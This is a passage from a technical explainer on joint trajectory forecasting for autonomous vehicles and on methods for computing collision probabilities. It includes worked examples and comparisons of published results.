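where pk is the probability of scene mode k and fk is the density that mode k gives to the recorded paths. Each mode receives a share of the correction equal to pk × fk divided by the sum in the brackets. If two modes have equal probability and give the recording densities of 0.2 and 0.05, they receive 80% and 20% of the correction. But a mode with reversing cars gives the recording a density near zero, so its paths again receive almost no correction, although its probability falls. Likelihood training helps most when several modes come fairly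 close to the truth.

In *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, each scene mode has its own learned vector that all agents share, so changing the mode changes every agent's path. Within a mode, mixture models of this kind usually treat the remaining uncertainty in each agent's path as independent of the other agents' paths. They can represent that agent B waits if agent A enters, but not that B waits longer if A is slow.

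### One agent first, then the others

Any joint distribution over two agents splits exactly into a marginal forecast for one and a conditional forecast for the other:

P(YA, YB | past, map) = P(YA | past, map) × P(YB | YA, past, map)

At the intersection, the model first forecasts that A enters with probability 0.6 and waits with probability 0.4. It then forecasts B for each of A's paths. If A enters, B waits with probability 1, and if A waits, B enters with probability 1. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.6 for A entering while B waits, 0.4 for A waiting while B enters, and zero for the phantom outcomes, in which both enter or both wait.

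M2I applies this to pairs of agents. It first predicts which agent is the influencer and which is the reactor, then forecasts several reactor paths for each influencer path (Rowe, Ethier and colleagues, 2022, *FJMP*). Six influencer paths with six reactor paths each give 36 combinations, and M2I keeps the six most probable. The number of combinations makes the method hard to extend beyond two agents.

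FJMP, the method of Rowe and colleagues, handles scenes with dozens of agents:

1. A program labels pairs of agents in the training recordings. If two agents passed through the same place within a set time of each other, the one that got there first is the influencer.
2. A network learns to predict these labels from the past alone, and draws an arrow from each predicted influencer to its reactor.
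3. If the arrows form a loop, the program deletes the least certain arrow in it.
4. The model forecasts the agents without incoming arrows, then the agents they influence, given the paths already forecast, and so on down the chain.

Six copies of this process run in parallel and produce six scenes. The method assumes that an agent depends only on its influencers' paths and that influence runs one way, but real drivers negotiate, and A may brake because B creeps forward. The direction of the arrow also has to be fixed before the outcome is known. If the arrow runs from A to B, A is treated as the influencer even though it waits in 40% of cases. The formula still holds in those cases if the network has learned what B does when A waits.

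FJMP improved only slightly on a version with the same encoder that forecast all agents at once. On Argoverse 2, its final error for the main agents was 1.921 metres, against 1.965 for the simpler version. For interacting agents, with distant vehicles included, it was 3.204 metres against 3.302, a 3% reduction. The improvement depended on an extra training task in which the network forecast rough futures directly from the tokens. Without that task, FJMP's error over all agents was no lower than the simpler version's. Rowe and colleagues add that long queues, where each car follows the one ahead, may require a lot of sequential computation.

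### One time step at a time

*MotionLM* forecasts traffic the way language models generate text, one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke presents driving as a conversation in which paths are sentences and the vocabulary consists of small movements. At each step, *MotionLM* assigns each agent a probability for every movement in the vocabulary and draws one movement per agent. It then adds these movements to the record and repeats.

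Baniodeh and colleagues use this design for eight agents at a time. Their formula is

P(scene) = product, over time steps t and agents m, of P(movement of m at t | all agents' movements before t, past, map)

The agents move independently within a time step, but each agent's movement in the next step depends on what all the others have just done. The model outputs 176 movement tokens for eight agents over 11 seconds, so each step lasts half a second.

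Suppose that A and B are both standing at the line, and that in the next half-second A starts with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The model draws these independently, so both start in 24% of draws. At an acceleration of 1 m/s², each has then moved about 12 centimetres. In the next step the model takes both movements into account and can forecast that B stops again. If it does, the result is a brief hesitation, which real drivers also show. Drawing the movements independently is more harmful at speed, because a car at 15 m/s covers 7.5 metres between steps.

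Each pass gives one possible future, so the model must be run many times to estimate probabilities. If A goes first in 38 of 64 futures, the estimated probability that A goes first is 0.59. For benchmarks, Baniodeh and colleagues reduce 64 futures to 12 representative paths per agent. Grouping each agent's paths separately discards the information about which paths occurred in the same future, so a planner that needs the joint forecast has to keep the complete futures.

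### Drawing hidden variables

A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) draws random numbers once, at the start, and converts them into a complete scene. The numbers represent information missing from the past, such as a driver's destination or impatience. Konstantinidis and colleagues use 32 numbers per agent.

Training uses two networks to produce distributions for these hidden numbers. One processes the past together with the recorded future, and the other processes only the past. A third network, the decoder, takes the past and a draw from the first distribution and tries to reproduce the recorded future. The training error has two parts:

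error = distance from the recording + β × difference between the two distributions

The second part pulls the distributions together, because on the road the system can use only the network that works from the past. To forecast, it draws hidden numbers from that network's distribution and decodes them. Training compares every decoded scene with the recording, which avoids the unsupervised modes of winner-takes-all training, where only the best forecast in a list is trained.

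A low β lets the hidden numbers hold a lot of detail about the future, which makes the scenes varied but some of them unrealistic. The hidden numbers hold little detail when β is high, and Konstantinidis and colleagues found that the scenes then became minor variations on one outcome.

The draws for different agents are independent. The network computes each agent's distribution from the whole scene, and the decoder applies attention across all agents, so the paths can still be compatible. But the draws don't determine which car goes first. Suppose one of the hidden numbers measures eagerness. Separate draws can then make both A and B eager, a combination that recordings seldom produce, and the decoder may predict that both cars enter the intersection. Konstantinidis and colleagues suggest that future work use a single set of hidden numbers for the whole scene.

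### Starting from noise

A diffusion model also turns random numbers into scenes, but gradually. In training, a program adds random noise to the recorded paths, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to make them unrecognisable, and a network learns to remove it. To forecast, the system starts with pure noise in place of every agent's path and removes it a little at a time. MotionDiffuser, from 2023, applies this to several agents together.

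The initial noise is independent for each agent, as in the CVAE, but the network processes all the paths together at every step. If the partly denoised paths of A and B lead to the same spot, later steps can still separate them. The design therefore does not assume that the agents' final paths are independent. The drawbacks are that each forecast takes many passes through the network and that the output is a set of samples instead of a short list with stated probabilities.

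Designers can also steer the process by adding a penalty. In *Improving Consistency in Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Through Preference Optimization*, Azevedo, Achaji and colleagues use the repeller cost from MotionDiffuser. For two agents at distance d, it is 1 − d/r if d is less than a chosen distance r, and zero otherwise. The total is the average of the nonzero values over all agent pairs and instants. With r set to 4 metres, two agents 1 metre apart have a cost of 0.75, and two agents 3 metres apart have a cost of 0.25.

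### The methods on one base model

Published scores for these methods are hard to compare because the models differ in many other ways. Konstantinidis and colleagues therefore built several of the methods on one open-source forecaster, SIMPL, and tested them on Argoverse 2. Each model forecast six possible scenes, six seconds ahead, and was scored only on the one closest to the recording.

| Method | Final error | Average error | Share of agents missed | Collision rate |
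|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts, multiplied | 2.460 m | 0.978 m | 0.239 | 0.0094 |
| Scene-level training only | 2.515 m | 1.026 m | 0.266 | 0.0093 |
| The same, with a separate output network for each scene | 2.322 m | 0.947 m | 0.256 | 0.0091 |
| The same, with attention between the six scenes as well | 2.197 m | 0.904 m | 0.245 | 0.0085 |
| CVAE, β = 0.05 | 2.014 m | 0.844 m | 0.241 | 0.0153 |
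| CVAE, β = 0.5 | 2.112 m | 0.875 m | 0.238 | 0.0114 |

Training on whole scenes made the forecasts slightly worse until the team also changed the *decoder*, the part of the network that turns tokens into paths. In the original design, one small network produced all six scenes, and correcting one disturbed the others. Giving each scene its own network cut the final error from 2.515 to 2.322 metres. Letting the six scenes exchange information through attention reduced it further to 2.197 metres.

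The CVAE with the low β had the smallest final error, 18% below that of the multiplied forecasts. But its forecast agents collided with one another about 60% more often, which is consistent with drawing samples independently for each agent. The choice of model therefore depends on the measure. Yao notes that joint benchmarks score collisions separately because distance errors don't show whether the paths in a scene are compatible. A forecast collision between two other cars matters for planning mainly because the forecast positions of both cars are wrong from then on.

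The scores cover only the scene closest to the truth out of each six, so the team also looked at examples. In one, a car had to let another pass and then turned left. None of the six scenes from the best winner-takes-all model contained the left turn, and in one of them the cars stopped abruptly. The low-β CVAE had the car yield in all six scenes, then turn left in some and go straight in others. This supports the argument about unsupervised modes, but it is only one example, which the team chose for illustration.

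Wang, Zou and colleagues also started from SIMPL, and their version cut the final error from 2.44 to 1.52 metres and the collision rate from 0.02 to 0.01. These gains do not necessarily contradict the result for scene-level training, because the team had also given each scene its own output network and used a weaker baseline. That baseline treated each agent's first path as part of scene 1, each agent's second path as part of scene 2 and so on, although nothing in its training had linked them. The team also picked the baseline's best scene by the error of one target agent, but their own model's best scene by the error of all agents, which favours their model. The collision rates are rounded too coarsely to show the size of the improvement, which could be anything from almost no change to a fivefold reduction.

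Forecasters published in 2026 use attention over several candidate futures, which helped most in this comparison. *SHARP* (2026) first forecasts each agent separately. It then takes the internal tokens behind each agent's candidate paths, adds every agent's position in a common frame, and applies attention across all agents and across each agent's candidates to produce K joint scenes. Like the multiplication method, it starts from marginal forecasts, but it replaces the product with a learned combination, so the paths can still change to fit one another. In *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, the network combines information from all the agents' tokens for each scene mode before assigning that mode a probability, so the probability can depend on how well the paths fit together.

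### Outcomes missing from the forecast

A forecaster with several modes may produce only small variations on one outcome, which is called mode collapse. If A goes first in all six scenes, a planner will treat B entering while A waits as impossible.

Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025), in *Mode Collapse Happens*, measured how often this occurs when two vehicles' paths cross or merge. They searched the nuScenes recordings for pairs that started on separate paths and reached a shared stretch within six seconds of each other. They found 351 such pairs among 16,756 (about 2%), including 41 in the dataset's validation portion.

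For each pair and each moment, the team simulated the first vehicle speeding up while the second braked, and also the reverse. Both vehicles kept to their recorded routes and to comfortable accelerations of at most 1.47 m/s² along the road. If neither simulation ended in a collision, either vehicle could still go first. The team counted a mode collapse whenever a possible order appeared in none of the model's forecasts, and stopped counting once only one order remained possible. They identified the order from the line between the two vehicles, which turns clockwise if one goes first and anticlockwise if the other does.

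They tested AgentFormer, a learned model that outputs five joint scenes, against two simple alternatives. The first assumed constant velocity. The second, which they call an oracle, received the vehicles' true routes but not their speeds. It generated combinations of constant speed, acceleration and braking for the interacting vehicles, discarded those in which vehicles collided, and kept the five with the highest average speed.

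| Forecaster | Likeliest scene has the right order | Some scene has the right order | A possible order is missing | Final error, best scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer, 5 scenes | 74.0% | 89.3% | 69.8% | 6.48 m |
| Constant velocity, 1 scene | 80.6% | 80.6% | 100% | 9.04 m |
| Oracle, 5 scenes | 86.0% | 100% | 18.6% | 8.41 m |

AgentFormer left out a possible crossing order about 70% of the time. Its most likely predicted scene also had the right order less often than the constant-velocity forecast did, probably because the vehicles' current positions and speeds usually determine who goes first. Yet AgentFormer had the smallest distance error over all the validation scenes, so a model can score well on distance and still miss the order in which vehicles cross an intersection.

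The 70% figure overstates the danger because it includes orders that were possible but very unlikely. The cases where the model missed what really happened are more worrying. In the last moment before the order became inevitable, AgentFormer's most likely scene was wrong for 4 of the 41 pairs, and all five scenes were wrong for 2 pairs. These numbers are small and come from a single learned model. Hugenholtz and colleagues also tried a second model, but could only run it in a form that gave identical forecasts. Only six pairs had recordings covering a full six seconds before the decisive moment.

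Some collapse is unavoidable when a forecast lists only a few scenes. Three separate pairs of interacting vehicles, each with two possible orders, make eight combinations, so even the oracle's five scenes can't cover them all. Methods that draw samples can produce more scenes.

### Reducing collisions between forecast paths

Azevedo and colleagues tried to make existing forecasters more consistent without redesigning them. They adapted a technique for training language models to give preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. A program forms one scene from the agents' most likely paths, another from their second most likely paths, and so on. It ranks the scenes by their average final error plus 1,000 times the repeller cost, so scenes with collisions rank last. Further training on about 15% of the original data then raises the probability of the better scenes relative to the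 worse ones.

The team counted a collision when two agents came within 1 metre of each other. The table gives the number of scenes with a collision per 1,000 forecast scenes, first with all scenes counted equally and then with each weighted by its probability.

| Forecaster and dataset | Colliding scenes | Weighted by probability | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet, Argoverse 2 | 8.64 → 6.29 | 2.86 → 1.23 | 1.366 → 1.375 m |
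| FJMP without influence arrows, Argoverse 2 | 28.43 → 26.52 | 25.43 → 14.29 | 2.128 → 2.199 m |
| FJMP with influence arrows, Argoverse 2 | 25.34 → 25.20 | 29.40 → 27.83 | 2.013 → 2.020 m |
| BeTop, Waymo Open Motion Dataset | 12.81 → 8.14 | 11.55 → 7.24 | 4.153 → 4.453 m |

For QCNet, which forecasts each agent separately, the extra training removed about a quarter of the colliding scenes and cut the probability assigned to them by more than half, with almost no loss of accuracy. For BeTop, a joint forecaster, it reduced collisions by a little over a third but lowered accuracy by 7%. When the team had QCNet produce 15 scenes after the extra training and kept the best six, the number of colliding scenes fell by 64%, because having more scenes to choose from makes it easier to replace the bad ones.

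The FJMP models improved less. Azevedo and colleagues attribute this to mode collapse. If an agent's six paths are nearly the same, pairing them differently doesn't prevent a collision. Before the extra training, FJMP's influence arrows barely changed the number of colliding scenes and slightly raised their total probability. QCNet, which has no joint design, had far fewer collisions than FJMP with or without the arrows. Differences in the underlying model can therefore matter more than the choice between marginal and joint forecasting.

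The collision penalty may not have caused the improvement. When the team removed it and ranked QCNet's scenes by final error alone, the number of scenes with collisions fell slightly further, to 6.02 per 1,000. Accurate scenes rarely contain collisions, so ranking by accuracy may be enough. Training the network directly on the combined cost worked badly and produced unrealistic paths.

Forecasting fewer collisions also does not guarantee better probabilities. Real cars sometimes crash, and the extra training adjusts probabilities to create a ranking, without tying them to how often each outcome occurs. Wang, Zou and colleagues concede that their own model has a related problem, because there are so many possible joint scenes that the probabilities it assigns them lose their practical meaning.

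### More data and larger models

Baniodeh and colleagues studied how much joint forecasts improve when the same design gets more computing power and data. They used about 500,000 hours of driving from human-driven Waymo vehicles, in almost 60 million 30-second segments. They trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), under seven computing budgets. Each model used 5 seconds of history to forecast the motion of eight agents over the next 11 seconds.

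For each budget they found the model size with the lowest error, measured by the probability the model gave to the recorded movements. Two relations emerged, where C is the amount of computing used in training:

best model size ∝ C^0.63

best number of training examples ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the computing power, the best forecasting model is about 4.3 times larger and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. It is about 50 times smaller than the best language model trained with the same computing power. The team suspect this is because most driving is uneventful, so training needs a lot of data to cover the rarer manoeuvres. A small model also suits the limited hardware in a car.

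The lowest error at each budget fell along a *power law*, meaning that every tenfold increase in computing power cut it by roughly the same percentage. A power law with a fixed floor matched the results better:

error = a × C^b + floor, with b negative

For example, if the floor were 1.0, the present error were 1.4, and each tenfold increase in computing power removed a quarter of the error above the floor, three increases would lower the error to 1.3, 1.225 and about 1.17. Each increase would gain less than the one before. The floor might represent aleatoric uncertainty about what drivers will do, but Baniodeh and colleagues think other causes are more likely, including too little data, overlapping training examples and the limited description of the scene. If they are right, richer inputs could lower the floor, which more computing power can't do.

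Distance errors fell along with the training error. The team also adapted the models to drive in simulation and found that they failed less often as training computation grew. A drive counted as failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The failure rate therefore measures resemblance to human driving as well as safety.

More draws per forecast also improved the results. The team varied the number from 8 to 1,024 and kept six representative paths each time. Up to a point, a small model with many draws could match a larger one with few. Beyond that point, the larger model gave better forecasts for the same computation.

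A forecasting model also learns about driving from vehicles other than the one carrying the sensors. Models trained without the Waymo vehicle's own path among their targets could still forecast it. Ten miles of observed driving by other vehicles were about as useful for training as two to three miles of recorded driving by the Waymo vehicle itself. All the observations came from Waymo's sensors, so recordings from other sources may be less useful.

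The study by Baniodeh and colleagues supports a more cautious claim than Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which concludes that developers can begin to "know with certainty" that more and better data and larger models will improve performance. The study's compute budgets span a little over a factor of 100, the curve is already levelling off towards a floor, and Baniodeh and colleagues say the range is too narrow to establish a power law for distance errors or simulated driving. The trend has still shaped Waymo's engineering. According to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company now prefers a few large models to many specialised ones, and uses large "teacher" models to train smaller "student" models that can run in the car.

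## Computing the probability of a collision

The planner uses a joint forecast for cars A and B to estimate how likely a candidate path for the ego vehicle is to end in a collision. Engineers usually start with the probability of hitting one agent at one moment, then combine these probabilities across all the moments in the plan and all the agents in the scene. Combining them can introduce much larger errors than the calculation for a single moment.

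### One agent at one moment

Two vehicles collide when their footprints, the rectangles of road they cover, overlap. Seen from the ego vehicle, this depends on where the other car's centre is and which way the car is pointing. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, define the collision probability as

P(collision) = integral of p(x, y, θ) over every x, y and θ at which the footprints overlap

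Here x and y are the coordinates of the other car's centre, θ is its heading, and p is the forecast's probability density. Speed does not appear because the forecast positions already account for it.

Suppose the ego vehicle and car A, each 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide, drive side by side. The forecast puts their centres 3 metres apart, which leaves a gap of 1 metre. If A's sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and its heading is certain, the cars overlap when A is more than two standard deviations closer than expected, which has a probability of 2.3%. If A is turned by 10 degrees, one of its corners sticks out 0.38 metres further towards the ego vehicle. The gap shrinks to 0.62 metres and the probability rises to 10.6%. Many methods nevertheless ignore uncertainty in the heading.

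For a forecast with several modes, the total collision probability is the sum of the collision probabilities in each mode, weighted by the probability of that mode. If A has a 0.6 probability of entering the intersection, a 0.05 probability of overlapping the ego vehicle if it enters, and no chance of doing so if it waits, the total is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03.

The ego vehicle's position is uncertain too, since no car follows its planned path exactly. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, therefore simulate the controller that steers a robot back towards its path. If the simulation left out these corrections, small errors would build up and it would overestimate the probability of a collision.

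A collision probability does not distinguish between a scraped mirror and a head-on crash, so methods such as the one in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) also weigh the severity of each collision. The probability also depends entirely on the forecast. If the predicted positions are spread very widely, it can be small even for two cars heading straight at each other.

### Estimating the probability by sampling

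No simple formula solves the integral for two rectangles. Monte Carlo sampling avoids it by drawing many random positions and headings from the forecast, checking each for overlap and reporting the fraction that collide. It works with any vehicle shape and any distribution, but small probabilities need a lot of draws. For a true probability p and m draws, the standard error as a share of p is

√((1 − p) / (p × m)), or roughly 1 / √(p × m) when p is small

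If the probability of a collision is 0.001, 10,000 draws contain ten collisions on average, and the standard error of the estimate is about 32% (1/√10) of the true value. About one estimate in fifteen will be half the true value or less. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value takes 100,000 draws.

Even modest sampling noise can disrupt a planner. Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated a car with a target speed of 6 m/s behind another doing 2 m/s. The planner estimated the collision probability at each step from 1,000 random draws, and the car could overtake as long as the estimate stayed below 0.2. In eight runs with identical settings, the car took eight different paths, and in four of them the planner at some point found no permissible path. At a probability of 0.2, the standard error of 1,000 draws is only 1.3 percentage points, but that is enough to put a path just under the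 limit in one evaluation and just over it in the next. Reusing the same random numbers each time would make the runs repeatable but would not remove the error.

*Importance sampling* gets more information from each draw. The program draws from a different distribution, Q, in which collisions are common, and corrects for this by giving each colliding draw a weight:

estimate = (1 / m) × sum, over the colliding draws, of P(draw) / Q(draw)

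Suppose that under the forecast's own distribution, P, car A brakes hard with probability 0.01 and a tenth of these cases end in a collision, so the true probability of a collision is 0.001. If the program makes A brake hard in half of the draws, each of those draws gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. About 500 of 10,000 draws then end in a collision, and the estimate is 500 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 0.001. On average, this gives the same estimate as drawing directly from P, but the standard error falls from 32% to 4.4% of the collision probability.

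To use importance sampling, the program first has to find the likely kinds of collision. *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (Schmerling and Pavone, 2016) did this for a simulated aeroplane flying past obstacles, with a true collision probability of about 0.4%. The program searched for the most likely collisions, such as a wing strike at a particular moment, and sampled each of them more often. With 1,000 draws, the standard error was 0.043 percentage points, compared with 0.209 for plain sampling, which would need about 24 times as many draws to match it. Each importance-sampling draw took nearly twice as long, so importance sampling was roughly twelve times faster for the same accuracy.

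If Q makes one kind of collision too rare, a sample of that kind has an enormous weight when it does turn up, and the estimate jumps. This happened twice in one of Schmerling and Pavone's example runs. They reduce the problem by always drawing some samples from the original distribution and by adjusting the mix as results come in. Their program needed about two seconds on a single processor thread to produce a usable estimate. That was acceptable for a 13-second flight path, but a car that replans several times a second would need much faster hardware or a simpler calculation.

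### Calculating with circles

Circles are easier to handle than rectangles because two circles overlap exactly when their centres are closer than the sum of their radii. Tolksdorf and colleagues cover each car with a row of equal circles along its centreline. For a car of length l and width w covered by N circles, the smallest sufficient radius is

r = √((l / 2N)² + (w / 2)²)

The table applies this to a car measuring 4.5 by 2 metres.

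| Circles per car | Radius | Extra width on each side | Extra length at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.46 m | 1.46 m | 0.21 m |
| 2 | 1.51 m | 0.51 m | 0.38 m |
| 3 | 1.25 m | 0.25 m | 0.50 m |
| 4 | 1.15 m | 0.15 m | 0.58 m |

A single circle per car does not work for traffic in neighbouring lanes. If two cars pass each other with their centres 3.5 metres apart, the real gap is 1.5 metres, but two circles with a radius of 2.46 metres overlap. With three circles per car, the gap between the circles is 1 metre. More circles follow the sides more closely but stick out further at the front and back, so adding circles does not always improve the estimate.

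The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Choose a distance and direction from the ego vehicle's centre to the other car's centre.
2. For each pair of circles, one from each car, use a formula to find the range of headings at which they touch.
3. Merge the ranges that overlap, so that a heading at which several pairs touch counts only once.
4. Find the probability that the forecast heading lies in the merged ranges, and multiply it by the probability density of the chosen position.
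5. Repeat this over a grid of distances and directions, 20 by 20 in the timing tests, and add up the results.

The heading ranges depend only on the cars' sizes, so a computer can work them out in advance. On the road, it only has to insert the current forecast.

The circles cover each car completely, so whenever the rectangles overlap, the circles do too. The exact integral over the circles is therefore never lower than the true collision probability under the forecast. With three circles per car, the calculation was about 23 times faster than sampling with 10,000 draws, and it gives the same answer every time. The planner had failed in half of its runs with sampling, but with this method it completed the overtaking manoeuvre at all three levels of uncertainty tested.

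Tolksdorf and colleagues consider the overestimate small enough for planning. In their test with an oncoming car, the results for two and three circles differed by up to about ten percentage points, while adding a fourth circle changed little. However, an overestimate that is small in percentage points can be large relative to a small probability. If the two cars pass with a real gap of 1.5 metres, the sideways standard deviation is 0.5 metres and the headings are certain, the true probability of overlap when the cars are level is 0.13%. The three-circle version reduces the gap to 1 metre and gives 2.3%, about 17 times as much, so a planner with a limit of 1% would reject a safe pass.

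*MoCCA* (Kern and Birkner, May 2026) is faster but lacks the guarantee. It uses one small circle per car and slides it along the centreline to the point closest to the other car. Kern and Birkner compared computing times for cars measuring 5 by 2.2 metres.

| Method | Mean time per estimate | Can it underestimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 10,000 draws | 13.5 ms | Yes, by chance |
| Three fixed circles per car | 0.601 ms | No |
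| One movable circle per car (MoCCA) | 0.045 ms | Yes |
| One fixed circle per car | 0.038 ms | No |

The movable circle covers only about half of the car. If the car is at an unexpected angle, an uncovered corner can hit the ego vehicle without being counted. Kern and Birkner derive an upper limit on the probability of such missed collisions. This limit reached 49.6% in their tests, when the circles were 0.19 metres apart and the heading had a standard deviation of 0.5 radians, or 29 degrees. MoCCA can also overestimate the collision probability. In one pass with little uncertainty about the heading, it gave 0.325, while sampling gave 0.023.

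Kern and Birkner propose adding a safety distance to the circles, which limits the missed probability to 0.3%. By their formula, the distance for these cars is 0.15 metres if the heading's standard deviation is 0.1 radians, 0.66 metres at 0.2 radians and 41 metres at 0.5 radians, so the correction is practical only when the heading is fairly certain. The probability can also change abruptly when the two cars are parallel, as cars on a motorway are most of the time, because the closest point can jump from one end of a car to the other.

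One large fixed circle seems better than MoCCA for quickly ruling out distant cars, since it is slightly faster and can't underestimate the collision probability. The planner can then use three circles for the remaining cars. Kern and Birkner themselves recommend the multi-circle method where accuracy matters more.

The method in *Conservative collision prediction and avoidance for stochastic trajectories in continuous time* (Calliess, Osborne and Roberts, 2018) needs even less information about the forecast, using only the mean and covariance of each position. It draws a box around each vehicle that must contain most of the probability, whatever the shape of the distribution, and rules out a likely collision if the boxes stay far enough apart. The test can raise false alarms but can't miss a collision probability above the chosen threshold.

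Bounds that hold for any distribution with a given mean and variance require much larger safety margins than a Gaussian assumption does. The best-known of these bounds, Chebyshev's inequality, states that a quantity lies more than k standard deviations from its mean with a probability of at most 1/k². Limiting that probability to 0.001 takes a margin of 32 standard deviations, compared with 3.3 for a Gaussian. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the margin is 16 metres instead of 1.6.

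Other approximations can overestimate or underestimate the collision probability. In an example from *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023), careful numerical integration gave a probability of 14.82%, while an older approximation gave 0.61%. Engineers should therefore check any fast formula against an estimate from many random samples before relying on it.

### From one moment to a whole plan

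A planner needs the probability that a collision occurs at some point during the plan. Suppose the plan has 20 time steps and the collision probability at each is 0.01. Adding these probabilities gives 0.20. Treating the steps as independent gives 1 − 0.99^20 = 0.18. But if the collisions at every step occur in the same 1% of possible futures, the answer is 0.01. All three results are consistent with the step probabilities, so the step probabilities alone don't determine the collision probability for the whole plan.

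The same-futures case is realistic for a car that might drift into the ego vehicle's lane and stay there, because the two cars overlap at every later step if it drifts and at none if it doesn't. At the other extreme, each step may be dangerous in different futures. For example, a car crossing at speed might reach the ego vehicle's path early in one future and late in another.

Shorter time steps make the answer less accurate when the probabilities at each step are added or the steps are treated as independent, even though shorter steps should make it more accurate. The table shows the same plan divided into more steps, with the probability at each step still 0.01.

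| Steps | Adding | Assuming independence | Same futures every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.01 |

Schmerling and Pavone point out that both shortcuts approach a value of one or more as the steps get finer, regardless of the real danger. They add that the shortcuts can still be useful for ranking plans, but not for checking a plan against a fixed limit.

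The correct answer depends on how long the overlaps last. If the simulated cars can drive through each other, then

P(collision during the plan) = sum of the step probabilities / average number of steps for which a colliding future overlaps

If the probabilities of overlap at each step add up to 0.20, and the vehicles overlap for five steps in every future where they collide, the plan's collision probability is 0.20 / 5 = 0.04. Halving the time step doubles both the sum and the number of overlapping steps, so the collision probability stays the same.

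Weiss and Behl (2025), in *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, compared methods for estimating collision probability. They took 446 overtaking manoeuvres from a Formula One video game, each lasting up to six seconds, and gave the other car's position an uncertainty that grew from 0.1 to 1 metre. They computed reference probabilities by drawing 2,000 complete paths for that car and checking each for collisions at 128 moments. A method that assumes independent time steps had a mean error of 0.450, or 45 percentage points, while one that adds the probabilities of colliding samples had an error of 0.135. For the same step probabilities, adding always gives an estimate at least as high as assuming independence does, so the second method's smaller error probably came from other parts of its design.

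Weiss and Behl's own method had an error of 0.065 and took 1 millisecond, compared with 55 for the reference calculation. It converts the overlap probability p at each moment into a collision rate and combines the rates over time:

P(collision during the plan) = 1 − exp(−integral of p / (1 − p) over time)

When the team replaced their approximate values of p with values from dense sampling, the error fell only to 0.058. Most of the remaining error therefore came from combining the moments.

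The formula may not transfer well to ordinary traffic. For small probabilities, it gives roughly the integral of p over time in seconds, which is correct only if the vehicles overlap for about one second in futures where they collide. That may suit racing cars overtaking each other. But a car crossing at 15 m/s in front of a stationary ego vehicle covers its own length plus the ego vehicle's width, 6.5 metres in total, so the overlap lasts only 0.43 seconds. The formula would then give less than half the true probability. It would overestimate the probability for a car that drifts sideways into the ego vehicle's space and stays there.

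Altendorfer and Wilkmann (2017), in *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications*, avoid this problem by calculating when the other car first touches the ego vehicle. They argue that the question "What is the probability of collision within the next three ..." can't be answered with overlap probabilities. Integrating these over time gives a quantity measured in seconds, not a probability. An overlap at a given moment also usually comes from a collision that began earlier, and a collision is no longer counted once the other car's predicted path has passed through the ego vehicle.

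One method calculates the rate at which another car's possible paths enter the ego vehicle's outline. For the front bumper, the rate is the probability density of the other car being at the bumper, multiplied by its average speed towards the bumper. If the density is 0.02 per metre and the car is approaching at 2 m/s, the rate is 0.04 per second. Over three seconds at that rate, the probability of a collision is at most 0.12.

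The result is an upper bound because a path that enters, leaves and enters again counts twice. In the team's simulations, about 4.5 million of 10 million paths collided, and only 0.2% of those entered more than once. The team also cut the number of evaluations of the rate from 120 to 12 or 13 by concentrating on the times when a collision was most likely.

The method requires a distribution for the other car's velocity as well as its position at each moment, but many forecasters supply only positions. In its basic form, the method also represents the other car as a single point, though Altendorfer and Wilkmann extend it to the car's corners.

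The most direct solution is to sample complete paths for the other vehicles. In each sampled future, the program moves the ego vehicle along its plan and checks whether it overlaps another vehicle at any time. The fraction of futures with an overlap is the estimated collision probability, and it requires no assumption about how the time steps depend on one another. Each sampled path must be realistic from start to finish, because drawing the position at each step separately brings the estimate closer to the one for independent steps.

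When a system samples complete paths, the number of sampled futures limits how small a collision probability it can report. With 64 futures, the smallest probability above zero is 1/64, or about 1.6%. The system can also miss collisions if its time steps are too long. With steps of half a second, a fast car can pass through the ego vehicle's position between two checks, so the system has to interpolate the movement between them.

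### From one agent to many

Several agents raise the same question as several time steps. For a fixed plan, the probability of hitting at least one agent can't be lower than the largest single probability, and it can't be higher than their sum. For two agents,

P(hit A or B) = P(hit A) + P(hit B) − P(paths of both A and B conflict with the plan)

Only the last term requires a joint forecast. Separate forecasts are enough for the other two.

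| Probability for each agent | Agents | Same futures | Independent | Never in the same future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0396 | 0.04 |
| 0.002 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.0198 | 0.02 |

When two agents each have a 0.5 probability of colliding with the ego vehicle, the probability of at least one collision is 0.5 if they act alike, for example because both respond to the same traffic light. It is 0.75 if they act independently, and 1.0 if exactly one of them goes. The intersection with cars A and B is close to the last case. If following its plan would make the ego vehicle hit whichever car enters, the joint forecast gives a collision probability of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Treating the separate forecasts as independent gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76, because it includes a 24% chance that both cars wait.

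If two agents each have a collision probability of 0.02, assuming independence gives a combined probability of 0.0396, close to the highest possible value of 0.04. The two values are close whenever the probabilities are small. If the separate probabilities add up to s, assuming independence understates the combined probability by at most s²/2. For a plan whose probabilities add up to 0.01, the limit is 0.00005, which is negligible next to the errors in the forecast itself. Using the sum instead avoids even this understatement.

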